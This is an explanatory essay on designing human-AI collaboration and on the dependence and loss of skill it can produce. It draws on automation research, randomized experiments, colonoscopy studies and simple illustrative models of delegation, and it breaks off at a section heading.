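# Designing human-AI collaboration, and the dependence it produces

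## What designed collaboration with an AI is, and what dependence is

Human-AI collaboration is work that a person and an AI system do together. For example, a programmer lets an assistant draft functions, a doctor reads a scan alongside a diagnostic model, or an office worker has a chatbot turn notes into a memo. Much of this is default use, in which no user, employer or developer has planned how to divide the work. Someone opens the tool, types a request and keeps whatever habit forms. In designed collaboration, someone has deliberately chosen what the AI does, what the person does, what to request and how to check the result. In both cases the person comes to depend on the system, and researchers have studied for some forty years when that dependence does harm.

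### Reliance and dependence

Reliance is acting on an AI's output in a particular case. A manager who sends a client an AI's translation has relied on it. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and one can occur without the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

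Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Older work often uses the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for these failures, after a 1997 paper by the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley.

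Appropriate reliance is accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, like an editor who keeps nine of an AI's corrections and rejects the tenth because it changes the meaning. A user who accepts all 100 answers from an assistant that is right in 90 of them may well do better than alone, but is not relying on it appropriately, because they have not told the right answers from the wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) class this as mere compliance. Accepting everything may still be sensible if checking takes a lot of effort and the ten errors do little harm.

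"Right" and "wrong" outputs are also harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance as trusting the AI where it performs worse than a person. By that standard, accepting a flawed answer does no harm if the person's own would have been worse. A sales forecast, for example, almost never hits the exact figure, so a "wrong" forecast is best understood as one with a mistake that somebody could have found at the time, such as a week of sales counted twice.

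Dependence is a lasting state in which a person does a task worse, or not at all, without the AI. A driver who can no longer find the way across town without a navigation app depends on it, even if the app has never been wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish single failures of judgment from the longer pattern of substituting a system for one's own judgment and learning, and observe that each can arise without the other. Someone who accepts an invented legal citation on the first day of using a chatbot has overrelied on it without becoming dependent.

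Researchers disagree about what should count as dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 about dependence, and the answers centred on constant use, the wish for efficiency and handing tasks over. Seventy-four of them said they felt dependent but did not score as dependent on the existing scales, many of which draw on clinical ideas of addiction. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies real conversations with AI, does not count long sessions or heavy technical use as dependency if the user still functions independently. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners, who mostly described a functional dependence in which the tools had become routine because they were useful.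 The paper calls this dependence "not inherently problematic". That seems right, but dependence in the sense used here is a matter of how well people would work without the tools, which a survey of habits cannot show.

### Bainbridge's argument

The concern is older than chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers tended to see human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them, but didn't know how to automate every task. Operators were left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

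Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets the process swinging around its target. An expert who has only been watching may have become inexperienced again, and he needs more skill than on an ordinary shift because he takes over when something is already wrong. His knowledge of the process fades too, because people build such knowledge by acting and seeing the result, and they easily retrieve only what they use often. He also needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must respond quickly to a fault doesn't have that time.

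Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that a company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

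She expected the problem to grow because the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and nobody could expect the next generation to have those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, might therefore need the most spending on training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Aviation adopted simulator practice, and Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes training sessions that routinely inject faults so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. It also cites China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, when reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation and the Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet.

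Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, systems that take many steps on their own and ask the user to approve some of them. They summarise their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is already running. This is a position paper, and some of its support comes from developers' own accounts of losing attention.

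Bainbridge's point about practice carries over to today's AI better than her half-hour limit does. The limit concerns people watching displays where almost nothing happens, so it has little bearing on someone who reads one AI-written memo a day. Her point about practice applies whenever a person has stopped doing the task, whether the task is writing memos or running a chemical plant. Researchers have since begun to test it on AI users in experiments on lost skill and persistence.

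### The choices that make up a design

If people keep their abilities through practice, how they divide work with an AI partly determines what they will be able to do later. That division depends on four choices, which arise in roughly this order.

Task scoping means deciding which parts of a task the AI does, how far it may go and where a person steps in. Somebody then has to tell the AI what the result is for, what it must leave out and what form it should take. Whether anybody checks the output, and how well, depends largely on its legibility, meaning how easily the intended reader can understand and check it. The last choice is which parts of the work the person keeps doing, and it is the easiest to skip because skipping it on any one day does no harm.

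*The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025), a current teaching framework, covers much of the same ground with four competencies. Delegation is deciding whether, when and how to use AI, including which parts of a task go to the AI, the person or both. Description is telling the AI what to produce, how to go about it and, if it will later act by itself, how to behave then. Discernment is judging what the AI produces and whether the collaboration is going well. Diligence is taking responsibility for the result by using AI ethically, being open about its role, and verifying the work before vouching for it. Anthropic's *The 4D Framework*, from a course built on the framework, arranges the competencies in two loops. Description and discernment repeat within the work, while delegation and diligence form an outer loop around it.

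The first three competencies closely match the first three choices, but the fourth, diligence, does not. Diligence means taking responsibility for the work one releases, and none of the framework's twelve sub-skills covers maintaining one's own ability to do that work. Delegation comes nearest, but its stated aim is to assign tasks "optimally" for the project at hand. A person could therefore follow the framework consistently for two years and still end up unable to do the job alone.

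The framework is widely used, with more than 90,000 reported enrolments in its courses, but that isn't evidence that following it improves anyone's work. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for eleven of the behaviours the framework associates with fluency in 9,830 conversations with the company's Claude models. Users told Claude how they wanted it to work with them in only 30% of the conversations. When a conversation produced a finished object such as a document or code, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to state their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Anthropic acknowledges that some of them may have checked elsewhere, for instance by running the code. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect of default use, in which users give plenty of instruction about the product but little about the collaboration.

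### One forecast, two ways of working

For example, a junior analyst at a retail chain might use an AI assistant to prepare a sales forecast every Monday, and the purchasing team might use the forecast to order stock.

In the default version, she uploads the sales export and asks for next week's forecast. The assistant returns a table and two confidently worded paragraphs. She reads them, finds nothing odd and forwards them. Nobody told her to work this way; it was quick the first time, and she carried on. One Monday the export includes a promotional week twice, the forecast comes out far too high, and the purchasing team over-orders. She misses the error because she has no expectation of her own to compare with the forecast. Some months later the assistant is unavailable for a morning, and she cannot produce a forecast without it. She never learned how, so she belongs to the later generation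 that Bainbridge worried about. Strictly, this is not deskilling, which means losing a skill one had.

In the designed version, she and her manager have divided the job between her and the assistant. The assistant cleans the export and calculates a baseline from past sales. She decides the adjustments for promotions and holidays, because a junior analyst is there to learn that judgment. In her request, she states the period, the purpose and what the assistant should do about missing or duplicated data. Before she opens the result, she writes down her own rough total. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and recommend it as a guard against anchoring on the machine's answer. The output shows how each figure follows from the export, so she can trace the largest ones back to their rows. Once a month she builds the whole forecast without the assistant and compares it with the assisted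 one.

### Judging a dependence

The designed version also produces dependence. After a year of it, the analyst will clean data by hand more slowly than a colleague who never stopped, and if the assistant is unavailable on a Monday, her forecast will be late. A design can influence what she depends on and how hard it is for her to work when the assistant fails. Four questions help in judging whether one dependence is better than another.

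One difference between designed collaboration and dependence is whether the person chose to rely on the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintentional, and the analyst in the default version became dependent in the same way. In the designed version, giving up the skill of cleaning data by hand was a deliberate decision. But the decision was partly her manager's, and a junior employee is poorly placed to judge the worth of a skill she has never had. Developers also influence the choice, since they set how an assistant behaves by default and have begun to write down what reliance they consider acceptable.

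Trust in an AI system should follow its reliability on each task, rising where the system has done well and falling where it has done badly. Hardly anyone minds that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that this is because the calculator is highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. A language model's reliability varies more between tasks. It may clean a table perfectly and then misjudge the effect of a bank holiday in the same confident prose, so its success with the table is not a reason to trust its judgment about the holiday.

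One design question is whether somebody can check the output. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that people rely on a system more when checking its work takes a lot of effort. For example, an analyst can check a total in a few minutes if the source rows are attached, but checking a total without them takes much more work.

One test of dependence is whether the person could carry on without the AI, even if less well. If the assistant is down one morning, the default analyst has nothing to send, while the other can draw on her monthly practice to send a rougher forecast by the afternoon.

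## How dependence builds up when nobody designs the work

The analyst in the default version came to depend on her assistant through a weekly habit. Several researchers think that a habit like this strengthens itself, because people who use an AI practise less, which gives them more reason to use it. Experiments support some steps of this loop, but nobody has yet followed the same people through the whole loop.

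### The feedback loop

The loop is easiest to see in someone who starts with a skill. For example, an accountant might have written his own spreadsheet formulas for ten years before his firm gives him an AI assistant. When he needs a formula that matches invoices to payments, he could work it out in twenty minutes, but he describes it to the assistant and has a complete formula within seconds.

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce the thinking a task requires. People offload whenever they write a shopping list or use a calculator, but an AI assistant takes over more of the task. An accountant using a calculator still has to decide what to divide by what, while one using an AI assistant only has to describe the problem.

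He therefore puts in less effort and gets less practice. When he wrote these formulas himself, he tried something, got an error and found out why. Now he pastes the formula in and checks that the totals look about right.

After some months the accountant is no longer sure he could write the formula himself. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people learn what they can do by working through problems alone, so those who rarely do so lose an accurate sense of their own ability. He may still have the skill, but if he doubts it he will ask the assistant anyway.

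Unaided work also starts to feel harder. Twenty minutes used to seem normal for a difficult formula, but now he compares it with the few seconds the AI takes. Liu and colleagues liken this to hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to get used to better circumstances and judge everything else by them. It can happen before he loses any skill, since the formula still takes him twenty minutes and that now seems too long. So he begins to hand over simpler formulas, including ones he could write in a minute, and gets even less practice.

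*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a similar loop and adds an external cause. As assistants become faster, cheaper and more capable, people hand them more complex tasks, so the loop can start in someone whose own ability has not changed. The paper also claims that no step reverses by itself on current trends, which seems too strong. An accountant whose assistant makes an expensive mistake may well go back to writing his own formulas for a while. The paper acknowledges that no study has tested the complete loop by following the same people over time.

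### A simple model

Some arithmetic shows how much the loss of practice could matter. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not estimate anybody's real skill:

next skill = (1 − d) × skill + g × (1 − a)

Skill is 1 for someone in full practice and 0 for someone who cannot do the task. The letter a is the share of tasks the person delegates to the AI, so 1 − a is the share they still do themselves. In each period, such as a week or a month, skill fades by a fraction d, and unaided work restores up to g. If d and g are both 0.05, someone who does everything unaided loses 0.05 and regains it, so their skill stays at 1.

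Suppose that the accountant delegates 80% of his formulas. In the first period his skill fades from 1 to 0.95, and the work he still does adds back 0.01, which leaves 0.96. His skill is about 0.68 after 10 periods and 0.49 after 20. Other shares give these results:

| Share delegated | Skill after 10 periods | Skill after 20 periods | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
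| 20% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

Skill settles at the level where practice replaces what fades, and it reaches zero only if the person delegates everything. The accountant would have trouble noticing the decline. He loses 4% of his skill in the first period, and the assistant is writing most of his formulas anyway, so he can judge little about his own skill from the quality of his spreadsheets.

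The model leaves out learning from the AI's answers. The accountant might see an unfamiliar function in a formula, look up what it does and use it himself the next month. A simulation in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) includes this kind of learning, but assumes that people learn far less from assisted work than from unaided work. If an assisted task taught the accountant a fifth as much as an unaided one, his skill after 20 periods would be 0.59 instead of 0.49. If it taught him just as much, he would lose no skill. The result depends heavily on how much people learn from assisted work, which researchers can measure, as Shen and Tamkin did in a coding trial and others did in school mathematics.

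The model also keeps the delegated share fixed, so it covers how delegation reduces skill but not how skill affects delegation. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) adds this second effect. In its model, people delegate more when the AI does the task better than they do, and less when it does the task worse. With a fixed share, skill always settles at a single level, as in the table. When the share can change, a person either reaches full skill and stops delegating, or loses the skill and delegates everything.

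Small differences at the start can decide which of these happens. With the paper's default settings, the dividing line for someone exactly as skilled as the AI, at 0.5, is delegating one third of the work. A person who delegates 30% gains more skill from practice than she loses by forgetting, so she becomes better than the AI, sees less reason to use it and delegates less. Someone who delegates 40% loses skill overall, so he falls behind the AI and delegates more. The line is lower for beginners, who can slip into the low-skill outcome after delegating only a little. A better AI also lowers the line, because people then need more skill before working alone looks worthwhile.

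Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to data about people, and both of its outcomes are extreme. They also assume that someone with enough practice becomes better than the AI. Where that is true, an AI can improve a person's work for a long time and still leave them worse off than if they had never used it. For tasks that the AI does better than any practised person, someone who hands everything over gets better results as long as the AI is available, but cannot check its work or carry on without it.

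### What people do when the AI disappears

Liu and colleagues tested part of the loop in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, published in April 2026 and last revised in October. In each experiment, one group worked on a series of problems with an AI assistant while a control group worked without one. Everyone then worked on three more problems without the AI. The researchers used the solve rate to measure unassisted performance and how often people pressed a "skip" button to measure persistence.

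In Experiment 1, participants worked through twelve fraction problems that became gradually harder. The AI group's assistant already had access to each problem, so participants in that group could get an answer just by asking. In the test that followed, the AI group solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more.

Some participants dropped out, which weakens that comparison. Someone who is bad at fractions has more reason to quit a set of twelve fraction problems when working alone than when an assistant can do the sums. The controls who finished may therefore have been better at fractions from the start. Experiment 1 had no pretest that could rule this out.

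Experiment 2 was larger and had a pretest of three problems. It also gave the control group a side panel with worked examples, which the researchers removed before the test so that both groups lost a source of help. The AI group again solved fewer problems. It also skipped slightly more, but that difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

To account for attrition, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the participants who had solved all three pretest problems, 143 from the AI group and 140 controls. The AI group solved 78% of the test problems and the controls 85% (P = 0.03). The skip rates were 7% and 5%, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.47). The restriction removed 59% of the AI group but only 54% of the controls, as one would expect if weaker controls had already left. The gap in solving therefore doesn't seem to come from attrition alone.

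The participants in Experiment 2 could use the assistant however they liked, and some asked for hints while others asked for answers. Those who asked directly for answers did worse on the test than everyone else, and worse than they had done on the pretest. Asking for answers may not have caused the lower scores, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who wanted to finish quickly would probably ask for answers and also put less effort into the test. Comparing their scores with their own pretest scores accounts for how good they were at fractions, but not for how much they cared by the end. A causal test would have to assign people at random to an assistant that gives hints or one that gives answers.

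Experiment 3 tested reading comprehension instead of fractions. The researchers recruited 201 people. The AI group answered five questions about short texts with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the controls had a panel of general reading tips. The researchers then removed both and asked three more questions. After excluding people who failed an attention check or the single pretest question, they compared 85 people in the AI group with 83 controls. The AI group answered 76% of the test questions correctly and the controls 89%. The skip rates were 8% and 1%. The researchers counted any answer that took less than five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. Both differences were statistically significant, and remained so when the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

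The evidence is stronger for worse performance than for reduced persistence. Solve rates were lower after AI use in all three experiments, but skipping clearly increased only in Experiments 1 and 3, and Experiment 1 has the attrition problem. In the restricted analysis of Experiment 2, the AI group solved 7 percentage points fewer problems but skipped only 2 points more. Since skipped problems counted as unsolved, this suggests that most of the difference came from wrong answers.

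Lower performance doesn't necessarily mean anyone lost a skill, either. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice phase. The controls had tried it by hand, while people in the AI group might only have copied the answer. The AI group had missed some practice, which is one step of the loop, but they wouldn't have forgotten how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes.

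The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after the assistant disappeared. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows or shrinks with daily use. The participants knew that their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, so they lost no money by skipping. The accountant, whose employer expects the spreadsheet to work, might persist for longer. Some participants may also have been annoyed, since losing an assistant that answers everything is a bigger loss than losing a page of tips. The experiments show that a very short period of AI use can change how people perform straight afterwards, but they cannot show that the change accumulates, as the loop requires.

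### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed evidence from ordinary work comes from colonoscopies. In these examinations, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection systems mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

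Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the doctors carried out some examinations with the AI and some without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations before to 22.4% in 648 examinations after. The fall was 6 percentage points, and the data were compatible with anything from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

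If the AI caused the fall in detection, about six more patients in every hundred went home with an undetected adenoma. The missed adenomas were probably not the most dangerous ones, since the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

The study was observational, however, so anything else that changed in those months could also have lowered the rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. The doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Allan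 Tucker, a computer scientist, noted that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Zhou's main worry is that the patients seen before and after the AI was introduced may have differed. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower afterward. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it, since men are more likely to have adenomas. But the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, and doctors who hurry this inspection find fewer adenomas.

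The examinations with AI provide another reason for doubt. According to Healthcare in Europe (2025), the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Yet Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Perhaps the doctors in Poland had become so much worse that the AI could only partly make up for it. A simpler explanation is that something like the heavier workload had lowered detection in all examinations, with and without AI.

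In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study more favourably, as what they call skill reallocation. If an AI reliably spots growths, doctors may pay less attention to every frame of the video and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI fails. This is a reasonable description of good delegation, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply to the letters, they call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials.

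Two longer studies did not find the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 examinations, half of them with AI. Detection without AI did not fall over time, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived improved even without it. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cautions that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team.

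In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a comparison they planned in advance. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate changed significantly from start to end.

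The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, too few to conclude much about beginners. For the experienced doctors, the data were compatible with odds of detection between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, so a decline as large as the 31% in Poland looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results do not come from rival teams.

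On balance, the evidence is against a large loss of skill from this kind of AI. It applies less to chatbots, because a doctor with a detection system still steers the camera, searches the bowel wall and decides what each growth is, whereas the accountant gets the whole formula from his assistant. The doctors in Poland and Japan also kept doing many examinations without AI. In the simple model's terms, they delegated a small share of the work and practised the rest, so we would expect them to lose little skill even if the loop is real.

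### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers can also study people who already have the habit by asking them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. All had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

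The researchers studied people's social lives and did not test their skills. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they worked each day. If the participants had depended heavily on ChatGPT for their jobs, they might have worked longer hours without it. But Zhao and colleagues measured time and not output, so some people may have worked the same hours and finished less.

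Their results on competence are more relevant to the loop, in which people lose confidence in their own ability and then delegate more. At the end of the fourteen days, the groups felt about equally competent. Two weeks later, when everyone was free to use AI again, the people who had stopped using AI for longer felt more competent than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported using AI less. This roughly fits the loop, if a break from AI restores some confidence.

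The support is weak, however. People who go two weeks without ChatGPT may feel capable just because they managed it, whether or not their skills have improved. The usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups in time spent on ChatGPT or messages sent. Dropout rates also differed, with 86% of the fourteen-day group and 74% of the one-day group completing the final survey. Of the fourteen-day participants who completed it, 19% had broken the rules by using an AI assistant.

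Zhao and colleagues' recruitment method matters even more for the question of dependence, because they accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who could no longer do their job without it would probably have refused, so the experiment may have missed the most dependent users.

Participants who gave up AI did not always work unaided, either. Asked how their social lives had changed, some in the fourteen-day group said they had turned to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. They asked relatives for recipes, for example, or brainstormed with colleagues. This may have made them less lonely, but an accountant who gets a formula from a colleague gets no more practice than one who gets it from an AI.

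## Choosing which parts of a task to hand to the AI

In the simple model of practice, the share of work people delegate determines how much skill they keep. Which parts they delegate also matters. An analyst could delegate half of her forecast by having the assistant clean the data or decide how much a bank holiday will raise sales. These choices carry different risks, and she stops practising different skills.

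### Splitting the task

Task scoping begins with listing the parts of the task. The Monday forecast has four: cleaning the sales export, calculating a baseline from past sales, adjusting it for promotions and holidays, and sending the result to the purchasing team. For each part, the analyst and her manager can ask how often the assistant gets it right, how much harm a mistake would do, how easily she could spot one, and how much she needs the practice.

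She delegates the baseline to the assistant because it nearly always calculates it correctly, and she can check it by recalculating one product line. She makes the adjustments for promotions herself because the assistant is less reliable on these, as the export doesn't include the marketing department's plans. Also, nobody knows whether an adjustment was right until the week is over, and she needs the practice.

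The risk of delegating part of a task depends on how much a mistake will have cost by the time somebody finds it. Cleaning the export looks like the safest part to delegate because it is routine and a mistake in a spreadsheet does no harm by itself. But the promotional week that appeared twice was a cleaning error, and it became expensive once the purchasing team had ordered stock.

She and her manager then set limits and hand-back points. A limit is something the AI may not do. The assistant may delete exact duplicates, but it may not fill in a missing week with a guess or send anything to the purchasing team. A hand-back point is a condition under which the AI stops and returns the work. If any week's sales differ by more than 30% from the same week a year earlier, the assistant shows her the rows and waits, a rule that would probably have caught the doubled week.

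Many organisations start instead from what the technology can do. *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) argues that this leaves people with "left-over" roles such as monitoring and handling exceptions. Bainbridge made the same complaint about process plants.

*Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for dividing a task between a person and an AI. A team observes how people actually do the task and lists the subtasks. For each subtask, the team writes down AI functions that would support the person and functions that would replace them. It then rates what remains of the person's job as low, medium or high on how regularly they still use the relevant knowledge and how much they can still learn from experience. The team revises the division until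 the ratings are acceptable, and only then designs the interface.

Zinsli and colleagues use the example of an invented company that prepares quotations for heating and ventilation systems. If an AI analyses the project data and derives the system requirements, the planners no longer know enough about the building to judge those requirements. The proposed design therefore gives the planners no AI support for the analysis. During planning, they propose systems and the AI lists evidence for and against each.

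The final design protects the planners' knowledge, but it leaves them to go through the mass of old quotations by hand. The company wanted AI partly because its staff could not get through them all. A compromise might be to let the AI find the relevant old projects and have the planners read them. Nobody has yet tested whether teams that follow the procedure keep more skill than teams that don't.

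### Levels of automation

Engineers have long used scales to describe how far a machine may act on its own. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed with a colleague in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

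Their main addition was to apply the scale separately to four stages of a task. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another, as in the analyst's designed forecast:

| Stage | In the forecast | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting and cleaning the sales export | The assistant, within limits |
| Analysing information | Calculating the baseline | The assistant |
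| Choosing what to do | Adjusting for promotions and holidays | The analyst |
| Acting | Ordering the stock | The purchasing team |

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging a design first by its effects on the person's mental workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors come second. Someone buying an AI tool would usually start with reliability and might never consider loss of skill.

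Critics object that a single scale makes more automation look like less human control, when a system can increase both. For example, an assistant could calculate the entire forecast while letting the analyst change any assumption and see the result at once, which would give her more control than she had with a calculator. Sheridan himself said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

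In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) propose a newer scheme, which grades a task's risk and complexity on three levels each and uses the grades to choose one of three roles for the AI. An autonomous AI does simple, low-risk work almost alone, such as approving ordinary requests for time off. An assistive AI shares work of moderate risk and complexity, such as inspecting infrastructure. For work that is high in both, such as medical diagnosis, they recommend an adversarial AI, which challenges the person's decision but leaves the person to make it.

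The adversarial role is a useful addition because the ten levels describe only how much of the person's job the machine does, and none of them has it argue with the person. The rest of the scheme is less convincing. It is conceptual, and Afroogh and colleagues leave its validation to future work. They also seem to contradict themselves. Based on a study of patient pathways, they advise keeping AI out of some medium-risk cases where uncertainty is greatest, but elsewhere they write that nothing justifies leaving AI out completely. They want roles to fit what the AI can do, but neither risk nor complexity measures whether the AI or the person is better at the task, which matters a great deal.

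### A break-even rule

Some arithmetic can help with the decision to delegate. The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. Delegate a task when

s + v + (1 − p) × [c × r + (1 − c) × L] < h

Here h is the time to do the task oneself, s is the time to specify it for the AI, and v is the time to check the result. The chance that the AI gets it right is p, and the chance that the check catches an error is c. A caught error takes time r to repair, and a missed one causes a loss L. The left side is the average total of time and loss from delegating.

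Suppose the forecast takes the analyst 60 minutes by hand, while delegating it takes her 5 minutes to specify and 10 to check. Repairing a caught error takes 40 minutes, and a missed one does the company harm equivalent to 300 minutes of work. In an ordinary week, the assistant is right 90% of the time and her check catches 80% of its errors. Delegating then takes the equivalent of 5 + 10 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 300) = 24.2 minutes on average, far less than 60. In a week with a bank holiday and no source rows to check against, the assistant might be right 70% of the time and her check might catch only 20% of the errors. The average rises to 89.4 minutes, and she should do the forecast herself.

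| | Check catches 80% of errors | Check catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 90% of the time | 24.2 minutes | 39.8 minutes |
| AI right 70% of the time | 42.6 minutes | 89.4 minutes |

With these numbers, delegating is worthwhile unless both the AI and the check are poor. Output that is easier to check can therefore make up for a less reliable AI.

She can also use the rule to decide when checking is worth the time. Her ten-minute check saves 260 minutes whenever it catches an error, so if it catches 80% of errors, it saves time on average as long as the assistant is wrong more than about 5% of the time. With a more reliable assistant, she would save time on average by not checking at all. But she can only know how reliable it is if somebody has been checking, so she should still check an occasional forecast.

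The rule leaves out the analyst's own mistakes, which favours doing the work by hand. If one in ten of her own forecasts contained an uncaught error, doing the work herself would average 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 minutes, including the losses from errors, and delegating would be slightly better even in the bad week. An average loss is also a poor guide where a single error could be disastrous.

The rule also leaves out practice, which is a more serious omission for dependence. Under the rule, she would delegate every forecast in ordinary weeks, and the one she builds by hand each month would be an hour wasted. Those twelve hours a year seem a modest amount of time to spend on staying able to work when the assistant fails. Her manager has to decide separately whether to set them aside, because the rule considers each forecast on its own and so leaves out the benefit of practice.

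### When people and AI do better together

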